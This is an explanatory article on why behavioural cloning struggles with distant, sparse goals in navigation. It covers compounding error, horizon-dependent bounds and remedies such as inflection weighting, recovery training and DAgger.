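# Why behavioural cloning misses distant goals, and how changing the demonstrator helps

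## What is behavioural cloning, and what makes a goal sparse?

Behavioural cloning trains a machine to act by imitating recorded behaviour. A teacher performs a task many times while software records, at each moment, the machine's sensor readings and the teacher's action. Supervised learning, which is also used to train image classifiers, then fits a model that predicts the action from the readings. This model, the student, gets no reward or practice during training, and takes over the controls when training ends. The teacher can be a person, a planning program or another trained network. In the literature, the teacher is often called the "expert" and the student the "learner".

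Students trained this way often do badly at reaching a single distant place, even though the task seems simple. They may predict the teacher's next move correctly almost every time and still not arrive. This is partly because of what the training optimises and partly because of how such tasks give rewards.

A robot moves on a ten-by-ten grid of square cells. It starts in the bottom-left corner, and its goal is the top-right corner. The *state* is the full situation, here the robot's cell and the goal's cell. The *observation* is the part of the state that the robot's sensors detect. A forward-facing camera, for example, might show the next two cells but not a goal nine rows away. At each step the robot takes one of four *actions*: up, down, left or right. A *policy*, written π(a|o), assigns a probability to each action a given an observation o. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when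 the robot reaches the goal or runs out of time. The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in an episode or on the path to the goal. The shortest routes take 18 moves. The teacher always drives the same one, nine moves right along the bottom row and then nine up the right-hand column.

### The cloning objective

One demonstration of this route supplies 18 pairs of observation and action. How probable would those 18 actions have been if the student had been choosing? Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives the usual objective from that question. If the pairs are independent, the answer is a product of 18 probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving its maximum, and a change of sign turns the maximum into a minimum. With D for the set of recorded pairs and θ for the student's adjustable parameters, training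 looks for

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(o,a)\in D} -\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

Each pair adds a penalty that depends only on the probability the student gave to the teacher's action. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.05 for a probability of 0.95, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01.

No term in the sum measures what happens after an action. Suppose the floor has a hole just above the fifth cell of the bottom row. One student puts a probability of 0.1 on moving left in the starting corner, where it would bump into the wall and waste a step. Another puts 0.1 on moving up beneath the hole, which would end the episode. If the two students otherwise match, their losses are identical. In *PIRLNav*, Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to find household objects with this objective, which they describe as training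 that "mimics actions not their consequences". They did give extra weight to the steps where the teacher's action changes, such as the start of a turn. Mistakes probably do more harm at those steps, but the weight still comes from the teacher's record and not from anything that happened to the student.

### A reward that pays only on arrival

A reward is a number that the environment returns after each action, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A goal is sparse when the reward is 1 on arrival and 0 at every other step. Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, a standard practice environment, works this way. A player crosses a board of up to eight by eight cells, with holes in the ice, and earns one point only at the far corner. Stopping one cell short earns the same as never leaving the start. By contrast, the cliff-walking grid that EnvPool's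 *Toy Text* documents gives a reward of -1 for every step and -100 for a step off the cliff, so a disastrous move affects the reward at once. Other environments give a reward for each metre of progress towards the goal.

Reinforcement learning from scratch starts with more or less random behaviour, and under a sparse reward it has nothing to reinforce until an attempt succeeds. On the open grid, 18 random moves trace a shortest route about once in 1.4 million attempts. Longer episodes help on a grid this small, because a random walk eventually covers all of it, but they help much less in a building. Ramrakhya and colleagues' robot could move forward 25 centimetres, turn left or right, tilt its camera up or down, or stop. To succeed, it had to stop within a metre of the object in no more than 500 steps. Since stopping ends the attempt, a robot that picks uniformly among these six actions lasts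 six actions on average and moves forward once. Nearly every attempt returns 0, so the learner cannot tell a promising attempt from a hopeless one. In their experiments, reinforcement learning from scratch made no progress, but the same sparse reward worked when training started from a cloned policy.

Learners can sometimes reach sparse goals without being rewarded for progress. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved that finding a goal becomes tractable if every action carries a penalty, or if the designer initialises the learner's value estimates differently. Earlier results had suggested that an uninformed learner needs exponential time. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed a self-supervised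 algorithm that solves long goal-reaching tasks with no external reward and no graded series of easier tasks. Rewarding progress is the more common fix, but Ramrakhya and colleagues point to earlier work showing that the usual step-by-step rewards for object search penalise exploration, which a robot needs to do in an unfamiliar house.

Demonstrations remove the need for the search. A successful demonstration contains a path to the goal, and on the grid it gives the student 18 labelled decisions, whereas the sparse reward gives a single 1 at the end. Demonstrations are also attractive on physical machines, where real attempts use up time, equipment and supervision, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, and a failed attempt can damage something. But human demonstrations take time to collect too. Ramrakhya and colleagues collected 77,000 of them, which took about 2,378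 hours of people steering simulated robots.

### Success rate and SPL

Researchers usually score navigation with two figures. The success rate is the share of episodes that reach the goal. SPL, short for success weighted by path length, also counts detours. It comes from a working group's recommendations, which Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, set out:

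$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} S_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\ell_k}{p_k}\right)$$

Here n is the number of episodes, S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest path and p is the length of the path the robot took.

In one episode on the grid, the robot reaches the goal in 24 moves when 18 would have been enough, so it scores 18/24, or 0.75. In another, it copies the teacher for 17 moves and then stops one cell short. It scores 0, even though it agreed with the teacher on 17 of 18 decisions, about 94 per cent. Across the two episodes, the success rate is 0.5 and the SPL is (0.75 + 0)/2 = 0.375.

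Stopping matters in practice too. Anderson and colleagues recommended requiring the robot to signal when it has finished, so that it gets no credit for reaching the goal by chance and moving on. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) adds an "oracle" success rate, which counts an episode as a success if the robot came close enough to the goal at any moment. A wide gap between the oracle and ordinary success rates suggests that the robot has trouble stopping rather than finding the way.

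SPL alone is ambiguous. A robot that arrives half the time by perfect routes scores 0.5, and so does one that always arrives by routes twice as long as necessary. Reporting the success rate as well distinguishes the two, and *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) still lists both as the standard measures for object search. A clone that Ramrakhya and colleagues trained on 20,000 human demonstrations reached 52.0 per cent success with an SPL of 20.6 per cent. In its successful episodes, the ratio of shortest path to actual path therefore averaged only about 0.4.

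SPL and success rates can't always be compared directly between tasks. The same SPL allows more wasted distance on a longer path, so *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) rules out comparing SPL across datasets whose shortest paths differ much in length. Success rates depend on how close to the goal a robot must stop. The object-searching robots had to stop within one metre, while tasks with spoken or written directions typically allow three.

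### The states a policy visits

Neither the cloning loss nor the success rate records where the student goes when it drives itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard definition. Let $d_\pi^t$ be the probability distribution over states at step t when policy π has chosen all the earlier actions. The distribution of states that π visits is the average over the episode:

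$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} d_\pi^t$$

For the teacher on the grid, this distribution puts 1/18 on each of the 18 cells where the teacher makes a move, and 0 everywhere else. The goal cell needs no decision, and the demonstrations contain nothing about the remaining 81 cells.

Cloning minimises the student's average loss over the states the *teacher* visits, but the student's success depends on its loss over the states it visits itself. Distribution shift, also called covariate shift, is the difference in which states the two visit and how often. Ordinary supervised learning doesn't have this problem, because a classifier that mislabels one photograph does not change the next one. A robot that moves up instead of right at the third cell takes its next observation from the second row, where nobody has shown it what to do. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell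 (2010) bound how much worse than the teacher the student can perform, and their bound grows with the square of the horizon.

Training on the student's own states from the start is difficult because nobody can write down their distribution for a complicated world. We can only sample it by letting the student act, and it changes every time training changes the student. Leaving the teacher's path doesn't guarantee failure, though, because networks generalise. A student that has learnt to go right along the bottom row may well go right along the second row too, which is a good move on this floor.

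Engineers met this problem in the late 1980s with ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, but Pomerleau warned in *ALVINN* that training on a human driver would have to include examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake. The next version learned from a human driver. Pomerleau explained in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a person keeps to the middle of the road, so the network never sees a situation from which it must recover. To provide such examples, he shifted and rotated each camera image in software, making 14 extra views with the steering direction corrected to match. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour. Road-following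 is a forgiving task, though, because the road is normally visible in the image, simple geometry gives the right correction, and there is no destination to miss.

### Missing examples and missing information

One cause of failure is distribution shift, where the student reaches states the teacher never showed. Examples from those states would help in principle.

The other cause is that the teacher has information the student lacks. Suppose the goal in the grid is in the bottom-right corner in half the episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The teacher is a planner with a map that marks the goal, while the student has only a camera that shows the nearest cells. From the starting corner, the teacher goes right half the time and up half the time, but the student's observation is the same in both cases. The cloning loss is lowest when the student gives each move a probability of 0.5,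 and more demonstrations can't reduce it further. Even this best possible copy of the teacher heads for the wrong corner in half its episodes. Researchers call the loss that remains after perfect copying the imitation gap.

The two causes can reinforce each other, since a student that arrives at the wrong corner is also somewhere the teacher never demonstrated. They still look different in a record of the student's run. A student that lacks examples goes wrong after it has left the teacher's path, while one that lacks information can go wrong on its first move, in a cell where it has watched the teacher act thousands of times.

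## How do small mistakes make the student miss a distant goal?

A student that matches its teacher on 99 of every 100 decisions makes about one mistake on a path of 100 steps. Whether it still reaches the goal depends on the effect of that mistake. A robot crossing an open floor may lose only a step, but one moving through a building may enter the wrong room and never leave, because it has no demonstrations of what to do in that room.

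*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned to steer a car in a racing game from screen images and a person's steering. It passed the usual checks of supervised learning. A linear model predicted the person's steering well enough, and its error on recordings kept out of training was close to its error on the training recordings, so it had not just memorised its examples. But the car still failed three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra recordings fixed this. Each small steering error led to a view that was rarer in the training data, which made the next error more likely, and the car drifted towards the edge of the road. Researchers call this compounding error.

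### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on the damage. Suppose each step of an episode has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a step off the road and 0 for a step on it. J(π) is the expected total cost of an episode under policy π, and π* is the teacher. The per-step error ε is the probability that the student departs from the teacher's action, averaged over the states the teacher visits. With H for the horizon, which Ross and Bagnell write as T, the result is

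$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + H^2\varepsilon$$

The proof follows an episode up to the student's first departure from the teacher's actions. For simplicity, it assumes that the teacher always takes the same action in the same state, and that the student and teacher meet the same chance events. Until the first departure, the student has taken the same actions as the teacher, so it is in the state the teacher would be in. If ε_t is the student's probability of error in the states the teacher reaches at step t, then the first departure comes at step t with probability at most ε_t. The probability can be lower because the student may have departed earlier.

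After the departure, the demonstrations put no limit on what the student does. The proof therefore assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. Counting step t itself, there are H − t + 1 of these. Adding up over all the steps at which the first departure could come gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon_t\,(H-t+1) \le H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t = H \cdot H\varepsilon$$

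The final equality holds because ε is the average of the H values ε_t, so they add up to Hε. One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can spoil.

Replacing H − t + 1 by H roughly doubles the bound if errors are spread evenly over the episode, but it loses nothing if they all occur at the first step. Suppose a path of 100 steps begins with a fork, and the student takes the wrong branch in 10 per cent of episodes but makes no other mistakes on the teacher's path. Its error rate ε, averaged over the 100 steps, is 0.1 per cent. Each wrong turn spoils all 100 steps, so the expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which equals H²ε = 100² × 0.001.

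Ross and colleagues confirm that the bound is tight in this sense, and cite Kääriäinen's 2006 example of predicting a sequence one item at a time. The predictor errs at a rate ε when it is given the correct previous item, but in use it has to continue from its own output. For ε = 1 per cent and 100 items, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with one if the errors were independent.

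The bound is a worst case, and even a small ε can make it useless. The total penalty for an episode can't exceed H, so on a 100-step path the bound adds no information once ε reaches 1 per cent. Under other assumptions, theorists have proved bounds that do not grow with the horizon, and training on the states the student itself visits can remove one factor of H.

### One mistake on the way to a sparse goal

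When the goal is sparse, an episode costs 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. A departure at step 3 and a departure at step 97 can both cost at most 1, so the factor that counted spoiled steps disappears. The proof otherwise runs as before and gives

$$\text{success}(\pi) \ge \text{success}(\pi^*) - H\varepsilon$$

The loss of success also cannot exceed 1, whereas the earlier cost could reach H. As a share of the most the student can lose, the bound is Hε in both cases, so the new bound is no gentler than the earlier H²ε.

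Small mistakes do the most harm when a single one ends the attempt, as on a narrow walkway with a drop on either side. If the student errs independently with probability ε at each of H steps, it reaches the goal with probability (1 − ε)^H.

| Steps to the goal | Success at ε = 1% | Guaranteed minimum, 1 − Hε | ε needed for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 1.05% |
| 50 | 61% | 50% | 0.21% |
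| 100 | 37% | 0% | 0.11% |
| 300 | 5% | 0% | 0.035% |

To reach a goal three times as far away just as often, a student must make about a third as many errors per step. On this walkway, a student with the same accuracy per step usually reaches a goal 10 steps away but almost never reaches one 300 steps away.

### Getting back to the path

On most floors, leaving the path does less harm than on a walkway. Suppose the path still has 100 steps and the error rate is still 1 per cent, but a mistake only uses up a step and leaves the student beside the path. At each later step, the student has a 0.1 probability of returning to the place it left. An excursion then takes eleven steps on average, one for the mistake and about ten to return. The student makes about one excursion per episode, so the journey takes about 111 steps on average instead of 100.

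Without a time limit, every run eventually reaches the goal. About 97 per cent do so within 150 steps and more than 99.9 per cent within 200. On the walkway, cutting the error rate tenfold, to 0.1 per cent, raises the success rate from 37 to 90 per cent. A one-in-ten chance of getting back raises it further, with no gain in accuracy. The student could even err at 5 per cent of its steps on the path and still reach the goal, after about 158 steps on average. The ability to recover can therefore matter more than a lower ε. At the original 1 per cent error rate, the student loses little efficiency, with an SPL of roughly 0.9 if every step covers the same distance.

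The theorem allows for this if we treat H as an effective horizon, as Bagnell suggests. The effective horizon depends on how long a single mistake can keep doing damage. In the example, a mistake spoils eleven steps, however long the path is.

Pomerleau found with ALVINN that a good driver's demonstrations contain no examples of recovery. A student that strays can therefore recover only by generalising from what it was shown, and it is probably less likely to succeed the further it has strayed.

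*Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) tested the effect of including error recovery in training. Its models direct an agent through tasks made up of subtasks. About half of the 1,503 test tasks were short, with up to ten subtasks, and the rest were longer. A policy trained only by supervised fine-tuning, a form of cloning, succeeded on 24.1 per cent of the short tasks and 13.8 per cent of the long ones. Training for recovery raised these figures to 38.9 and 29.4 per cent, more than doubling success on the long tasks. This training used reinforcement learning, so some of the gain may come from practice in general rather than from recovery in particular. The general-purpose model Qwen3.8-Max averaged 82 per cent progress on the long tasks but completed only 45 per cent of them.

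### Why average accuracy misleads

The calculations so far used the same error rate at every step, but in a maze most steps are easy and a few decide the outcome. A path might have 100 steps, five of them at junctions with two ways forward. A student that is perfect in the corridors and guesses at the junctions gets all 95 corridor steps right and, on average, half of the junctions, so its accuracy is 97.5 per cent. If a wrong turn ends the attempt, the student has to guess right five times in a row, so its success rate is (1/2)^5, or about 3 per cent.

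A second student might always pick the right branch but average 2.5 mistakes per episode in the corridors, where a mistake only bumps it against a wall. Its overall accuracy would also be 97.5 per cent, but it would nearly always reach the goal. Measuring accuracy only at the junctions would distinguish the two students, because the first scores 50 per cent there and the second scores 100.

*Embodied Question Answering in Photorealistic Environments with Point Cloud Perception* (Wijmans, Datta and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme form of the problem. A simulated robot had to find an object in order to answer a question about it, such as the colour of the sofa in the living room. It was trained on about 11,800 shortest routes through scanned houses, generated by a planner. The researchers found that a policy can score very well on such data by repeating the teacher's previous action,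 but it then misses every change of action. On the ten-by-ten grid, where the teacher drives nine cells right and then nine up, a student that starts correctly and then follows this rule agrees with the teacher on 17 of 18 moves. When it drives itself, it repeats its own previous move, so it goes right until it hits the wall and then pushes against it until time runs out.

### Giving more weight to changes of action

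Their remedy was inflection weighting, the method that Ramrakhya and colleagues later used for object search. An inflection is a step where the teacher's action differs from the one before, and the first step of an episode also counts as one. Training multiplies the loss at each inflection by

$$w = \frac{N}{n_I}$$

where N is the number of actions in the dataset and n_I is the number of inflections. All other steps keep a weight of 1. In the data of Wijmans and colleagues w was about 5.7, which means that fewer than one step in five was an inflection. The grid has two inflections in 18 moves, the first move and the turn, so w is 9. The turn then carries 9/34 of the total weight, about 26 per cent, where it used to carry 1/18, less than 6 per cent. A student that ignores the turn can no longer get a low loss.

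With this weighting, the students of Wijmans and colleagues finished closer to the object and with a better view of it. Networks with a memory gained the most. However, the students did not answer the questions any better. Their test episodes also began at most 50 actions, or about 3.5 metres, from the target. Later work supports the method in larger tasks. *Habitat-Web* (2022), which cloned human demonstrations of object search, found that it improved on plain cloning. *SignNav* (2026) uses it for robots that follow signs through large buildings, where the teacher may go straight down a long hallway for many steps, and combines it with DAgger to handle distribution shift. The idea also extends beyond turns. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) weights training samples so that a student with access to its own history does not simply copy its recent actions. It reports better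 policies than those trained with the plain average loss, in simulated locomotion and in driving.

A change of action is only a rough sign of an important decision. When the right choice at a junction is to go straight on, that step gets no extra weight, but a step around a harmless bend in a corridor does. Reweighting also doesn't supply missing examples or missing information.

### Loops, freezes and early stops

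In the recovery calculation, the student had a fresh chance of getting back at every step, but many real students don't. If a student has no memory, always takes its most probable action, and acts in a world where nothing happens at random, then returning to a state it has already visited traps it in a loop. It takes the same action, reaches the same next state, and repeats the loop forever. On the ten-by-ten grid, such a student reaches the goal within 99 moves or not at all. Two neighbouring cells are enough for a loop if the student moves right from the left cell and left from the right cell.

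Places that look alike make the problem worse. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that must get from an office to a printer. When it leaves the office, it is likely to end up in one of two places that both look like "hall" but need opposite moves. Any fixed rule for "hall" is wrong in one of them, and a robot that starts there never gets out, so the average journey is infinitely long. Choosing at random solves this, and the best such policy goes east with probability about 0.6 and west with probability about 0.4.

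A cloned student outputs probabilities, so it can draw its actions at random too, but this causes extra mistakes elsewhere. If the student gives the right action a probability of 0.95 at every step, it will make mistakes on 5 per cent of steps when drawing at random, whereas it would make none if it always took the most likely action.

Memory is a better solution, because a robot that remembers a failed attempt can try something else. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) analyses a branching maze whose goal is at either the far left or the far right. A fixed policy without memory takes the same path every time, so it finds the goal in at most one of the two cases and scores about a half on average. The ideal policy visits both ends and scores nearly 1. Memory also helps a robot avoid obstacles it can no longer see. Bagnell describes a drone that learned to fly through a forest but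 sometimes dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one.

A robot that keeps pushing against a wall is in a loop of a single state. Wijmans and colleagues trained some students with neither a camera nor a memory, and these learned to go forward at every step because that was the most common action in the data. They ran into an obstacle and stayed there until the episode ended. In these short tests, the obstacle often worked as an accidental brake, because the robot usually began facing the right way. Students with a camera but no memory collided less, so obstacles stopped them less often. Designers also add rules by hand to break such loops. *AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that follows written directions through simulated buildings. Its controller forces two forward moves after a run of decisions that only turn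 the robot.

Stopping causes a different kind of failure. It is the one action a robot can never undo, and each demonstration contains it only once. In a 100-step episode, a student that never stops is 99 per cent accurate but always fails. A student with a 0.2 per cent chance of wrongly stopping at each step ends about 18 per cent of such episodes early.

Karim and colleagues gave the rare stop labels extra weight in training and trained the policy on states it had reached itself. Even so, one of their trained models stopped more than 5 metres from the goal in 32.9 per cent of 1,839 test episodes in unfamiliar buildings, which accounted for 71 per cent of its failures. When they replaced only its stopping decision with a perfect one, success rose from 53.6 to 72.5 per cent. Varying the threshold for stopping over a wide range barely changed success. Across three trained models, 34.0 per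 cent of episodes ended in a stop without the robot having made any decision within 3 metres of the goal, so most of these robots had not driven past it. Stopping also depends on memory, since the model normally sees eight earlier images and never stopped in 300 episodes without them.

### Success rates as the goal moves further away

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) gives success rates for cloned policies in mazes of three sizes, partly from earlier benchmark results. The simulated robots are a moving point, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The recordings have no labelled goals, so training treats a state the robot reached later in the same recording as the goal of its earlier actions.

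| Robot | Cloning, medium maze | Cloning, large maze | Cloning, giant maze | Best reinforcement learning, giant maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 9% | 29% | 1% | 73% |
| Ant | 29% | 24% | 0% | 87% |
| Humanoid | 8% | 1% | 0% | 39% |

Cloning almost never succeeds in the giant mazes, although reinforcement learning does much better with the same recordings. Maze size is only a rough measure of difficulty, since the point robot did better in the large maze than in the medium one.

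Compounding error may not explain the whole decline. In a separate experiment on robot-arm tasks, Zhou and colleagues tested whether training on distant goals is itself harmful. They trained policies on goals at different distances, then tested each one with a planner that knew the solution and supplied a series of subgoals, all at the same short distance. Cloned policies trained on more distant goals did much worse, even though they only had to reach near ones in the test.

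Zhou and colleagues explain that a distant goal gives little information about the next action. Someone moving three objects can pick them up in six different orders and end with the same arrangement, so the arrangement doesn't show which object to pick up first. They proved that, under standard assumptions about the recordings, a future state never gives more information about the current action as it gets further away in time. They also measured how strongly a small change in the goal changes the policy's output. In policies cloned with distant training goals, this sensitivity collapsed for both near and distant goals, so the goal had little effect on what the student did.

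In ordinary navigation, the target usually stays out of sight for longer on a longer route. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) looked for the conditions under which existing navigation models fail. One of these models, Uni-NaVid, was trained with DAgger as well as on demonstrations. Its success rate was 34.8 percentage points lower on routes with many moves between rooms, and 37.3 points lower on routes where the target was out of sight most of the way. These two conditions often occur together, so the drops probably reflect missing information as well as compounding error.

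## Does failure have to grow with distance?

Cloned students usually do worse on longer routes, and the bounds H²ε and Hε both grow with distance. But these bounds assume the per-step error ε stays fixed as the path length H grows. A longer demonstration also contains more labelled decisions, so ε may fall as H rises. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that under certain conditions ε falls fast enough to cancel the effect of distance.

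### A bound without the horizon

The basic result applies to a deterministic teacher, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Training must minimise the log loss, which is the sum of negative log probabilities in the cloning objective. The policy class Π, the set of policies that training can choose from, must also contain the teacher. Let |Π| be the number of policies in the class, n the number of demonstrations, and R the largest total reward an episode can pay. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of demonstrations,

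$$\text{teacher's reward} - \text{student's reward} \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

For a sparse goal R is 1, and the left side is the difference between the two success rates. The horizon does not appear.

Suppose 100 bits can describe the teacher, which might have memorised "left" or "right" for each of 100 junctions. The teacher is then one of 2^100 policies. With 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 73, and 8 × 73 / 10,000 is about 0.06. The student's success rate is therefore at most 6 percentage points below the teacher's, whether the goal is 10 steps away or 1,000. With only 500 demonstrations, the bound exceeds 1 and adds no information. Counting policies also gives a useless bound for a network with millions of parameters, so the result is mainly a guide to how the loss scales.

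### Counting spoiled episodes

The proof counts episodes that contain any disagreement between student and teacher, whereas older proofs counted single errors. The teacher chooses the actions, and at every state it reaches, its action is compared with the one the student would have chosen. The probability that the two differ at least once in an episode is ρ. If they never differ, the student would have earned the same reward as the teacher. If they do, the student loses at most R, so its expected loss is at most Rρ.

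The value of ρ is the same whether the student or the demonstrator chooses the actions. Both policies would have produced any episode without disagreement under the same chance events, so such an episode is equally likely either way. Distribution shift therefore doesn't affect the proof, because the student reaches unfamiliar states only after a first disagreement, and the proof already counts any episode with a disagreement as a failure.

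The demonstrations limit ρ, and the simplest case shows how. Suppose that every policy in the class is deterministic and that training finds one that agrees with all n demonstrations. A policy that differs from the teacher in more than a fraction ρ of episodes passes this test with probability at most (1 − ρ)^n, which is less than e^(−ρn). The chance that any of the |Π| policies slips through is at most |Π|e^(−ρn). Setting this equal to δ gives

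$$\rho = \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

For the 100-bit teacher this is 0.7 per cent. Each demonstration is one chance to expose a bad policy, however many steps it contains.

The general proof replaces the test of perfect agreement with the squared Hellinger distance, which here measures how much two probability distributions over whole episodes differ. Minimising the log loss keeps this distance below 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, and the lost reward is at most 4R times the distance, which accounts for the factor of 8.

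Counting mistakes works as well as the log loss if the student fits every demonstration perfectly. If training stops short and leaves an average error of ε per step, Foster and colleagues show that the lost reward can again reach RHε. For the log loss, they prove a bound under imperfect training that has no factor of H. Part of that difference arises because they measure the remaining log loss per episode but the remaining mistakes per step.

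### What happens to the error rate on a longer path

The success rate on the narrow walkway is still (1 − ε)^H, but training on 300-step paths is unlikely to produce a student with an error rate of 1 per cent. Ten thousand demonstrations of that length contain 3 million decisions, and such a student would get about 30,000 wrong. Training would select a policy that fits better. If the bound limits spoiled episodes to 6 per cent, a student with evenly spread errors can err at about 0.6 per cent of steps on a 10-step path, but at only 0.02 per cent on a 300-step path. It succeeds about 94 per cent of the time on both.

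The older analysis gave a worse answer because it combined two worst cases that can't occur together. If one episode in 10,000 starts in a wing of the building that no demonstration visited, and the student makes a mistake at all 100 steps there, its error rate is 0.01 per cent and it fails in 0.01 per cent of episodes. The same number of mistakes scattered evenly would spoil about 1 per cent of episodes, but then about 100 of the 10,000 demonstrations would show the demonstrator choosing a different action from the student.

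The cancellation also requires the same rule to work at every step. "Follow the corridor and turn at the sign" works at step 3 and at step 300, so each extra step is another example of the same rule. Networks that use the same weights at every step, which theorists call parameter sharing, can learn such rules. If each junction needs its own rule, the policy class grows with distance. A teacher that has memorised 300 junctions takes 300 bits to specify, and the bound rises from 0.06 to 0.17. For a sparse goal, the loss can then grow in proportion to distance. If every step gives its own reward, R equals H and the quadratic growth returns.

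If the teacher sometimes acts at random, the bound is weaker and shrinks as 1/√n, but for a sparse goal it still doesn't contain H. The size of the bound depends on how much the teacher's random choices change the expected reward, so a teacher that chooses at random between two equally good corridors doesn't weaken it in this way.

### Four experiments with longer episodes

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction using neural networks as teachers. Each student had the same architecture as its teacher but started from random weights, so the policy class contained the teacher. They varied the episode length, from 50 to 500 steps in the first two tasks below. Regret is the teacher's reward minus the student's, on a scale where the teacher earns about 1.

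| Task | What the student does | What earns reward | Regret in longer episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Controls the joints of a walking figure | Moving forward and staying upright | About the same |
| BeamRider | Plays an Atari shooting game from the screen | Destroying enemies | The same or slightly lower |
| Car | Changes lanes to avoid obstacles | Reaching the goal | Slightly higher |
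| Dyck | Closes open brackets in the right order | A fully correct sequence | Higher |

In Walker2d and BeamRider, a longer episode means doing the same thing for longer. Longer episodes also provide more data, which may be why BeamRider improved. Car is closest to navigation. The car moves forward one cell at every step, sees a limited stretch of road, and fails permanently if it hits an obstacle.

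In Dyck, a small language model completes strings of three kinds of bracket, and longer strings are harder. Foster and colleagues argue that regret rose because the policy became more complicated. They cite the size of the teacher network's weights, which grew strongly with length in Dyck and only mildly in Car. This fits the theorem, but the size of the weights is an indirect measure of what the student has to learn. Results worsened with length in both tasks that gave a reward only on completion, so the experiments support the theorem better for sustained skills than for distant goals.

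In practice, students trained on squared error did about as well as those trained on log loss in Walker2d and Car.

### When the student cannot represent the teacher

In all four experiments, the student's network could reproduce the teacher. Theorists call it misspecification when no policy in the student's class can do so. Foster and colleagues show that if the best policy in the class still makes mistakes at a fraction ε of steps, a student trained to minimise mistakes can lose about RHε, however many demonstrations it gets.

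*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) showed that the log loss has the same weakness. Even when the class contains a policy whose episodes are close to the teacher's, training can pick another that is about H times further away in squared Hellinger distance.

A choice between two students shows how this can happen. On a 100-step walkway, the first student is perfect in 99.9 per cent of episodes. In the rest, it gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.01 at every step. Each of those steps adds 4.6 to the log loss, so its average loss per episode is 0.001 × 100 × 4.6 = 0.46. The second student gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.996 at every step of every episode, for an average loss of 0.40. Training therefore leads to the second student, even with unlimited data. If it draws its actions from these probabilities,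 it completes the walkway in 67 per cent of episodes, while the first student would complete it in at least 99.9 per cent. Always taking the most probable action would fix this student's failures, but it would not help a student whose most probable action is wrong.

Changing the loss doesn't fully solve the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any method that adds up separate losses for each step, including some that consult the teacher during training, can amplify the mismatch by a factor of order H. In their example for this result, the best policy's mismatch is only 2^(−H), which would be negligible in practice even after multiplying it by H. They also describe an estimator that compares the probabilities of entire episodes and avoids the amplification, but the optimisation is impractical for large policy classes. For one simple family of models, they show that, under a standard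 cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can remove the growth with H.

### Other reasons to consult the teacher

DAgger, in which the teacher labels the states the student reaches, became popular partly because its error bound grew more slowly with the horizon than cloning's. The new bound removes much of that advantage. Foster and colleagues constructed a task with two states, two actions and a reward at every step, in which every method, even one that can consult the teacher, loses at least a constant times H/n. DAgger can still make the loss grow more slowly with the horizon when each step needs its own rule.

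They also found benefits of interaction unrelated to distance. In one two-step task, the teacher's first move is random in a complicated way, and a student that learns from recordings needs many demonstrations to copy it well. A student that can consult the teacher only has to learn the second move, which corrects for any first move. This takes only a few episodes, however complicated the first move is.

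The teacher can also report how much worse each possible action would be than its own. In another of their examples, this feedback makes learning much faster when given at states the student visits, but does not help when added to recorded demonstrations.

Deliberate exploration can also help. Suppose the student doesn't know which of two teachers it is copying, and visiting one state would reveal the answer. The teacher never goes there, so the state is missing from the recordings, and DAgger doesn't seek it out either. A student that goes there on purpose can identify its teacher in a few episodes. Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived, and they do not measure how often real tasks resemble them.

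### Why continuous actions are harder

A robot on a grid can copy "turn left" exactly, but a student that copies a steering angle will almost always be slightly off. If the teacher steers 3 degrees and the student steers 3.01, that counts as a disagreement. Nearly every episode then contains one, so ρ is close to 1 and counting spoiled episodes gives no useful limit. The outcome depends instead on whether these small errors stay small as the episode continues.

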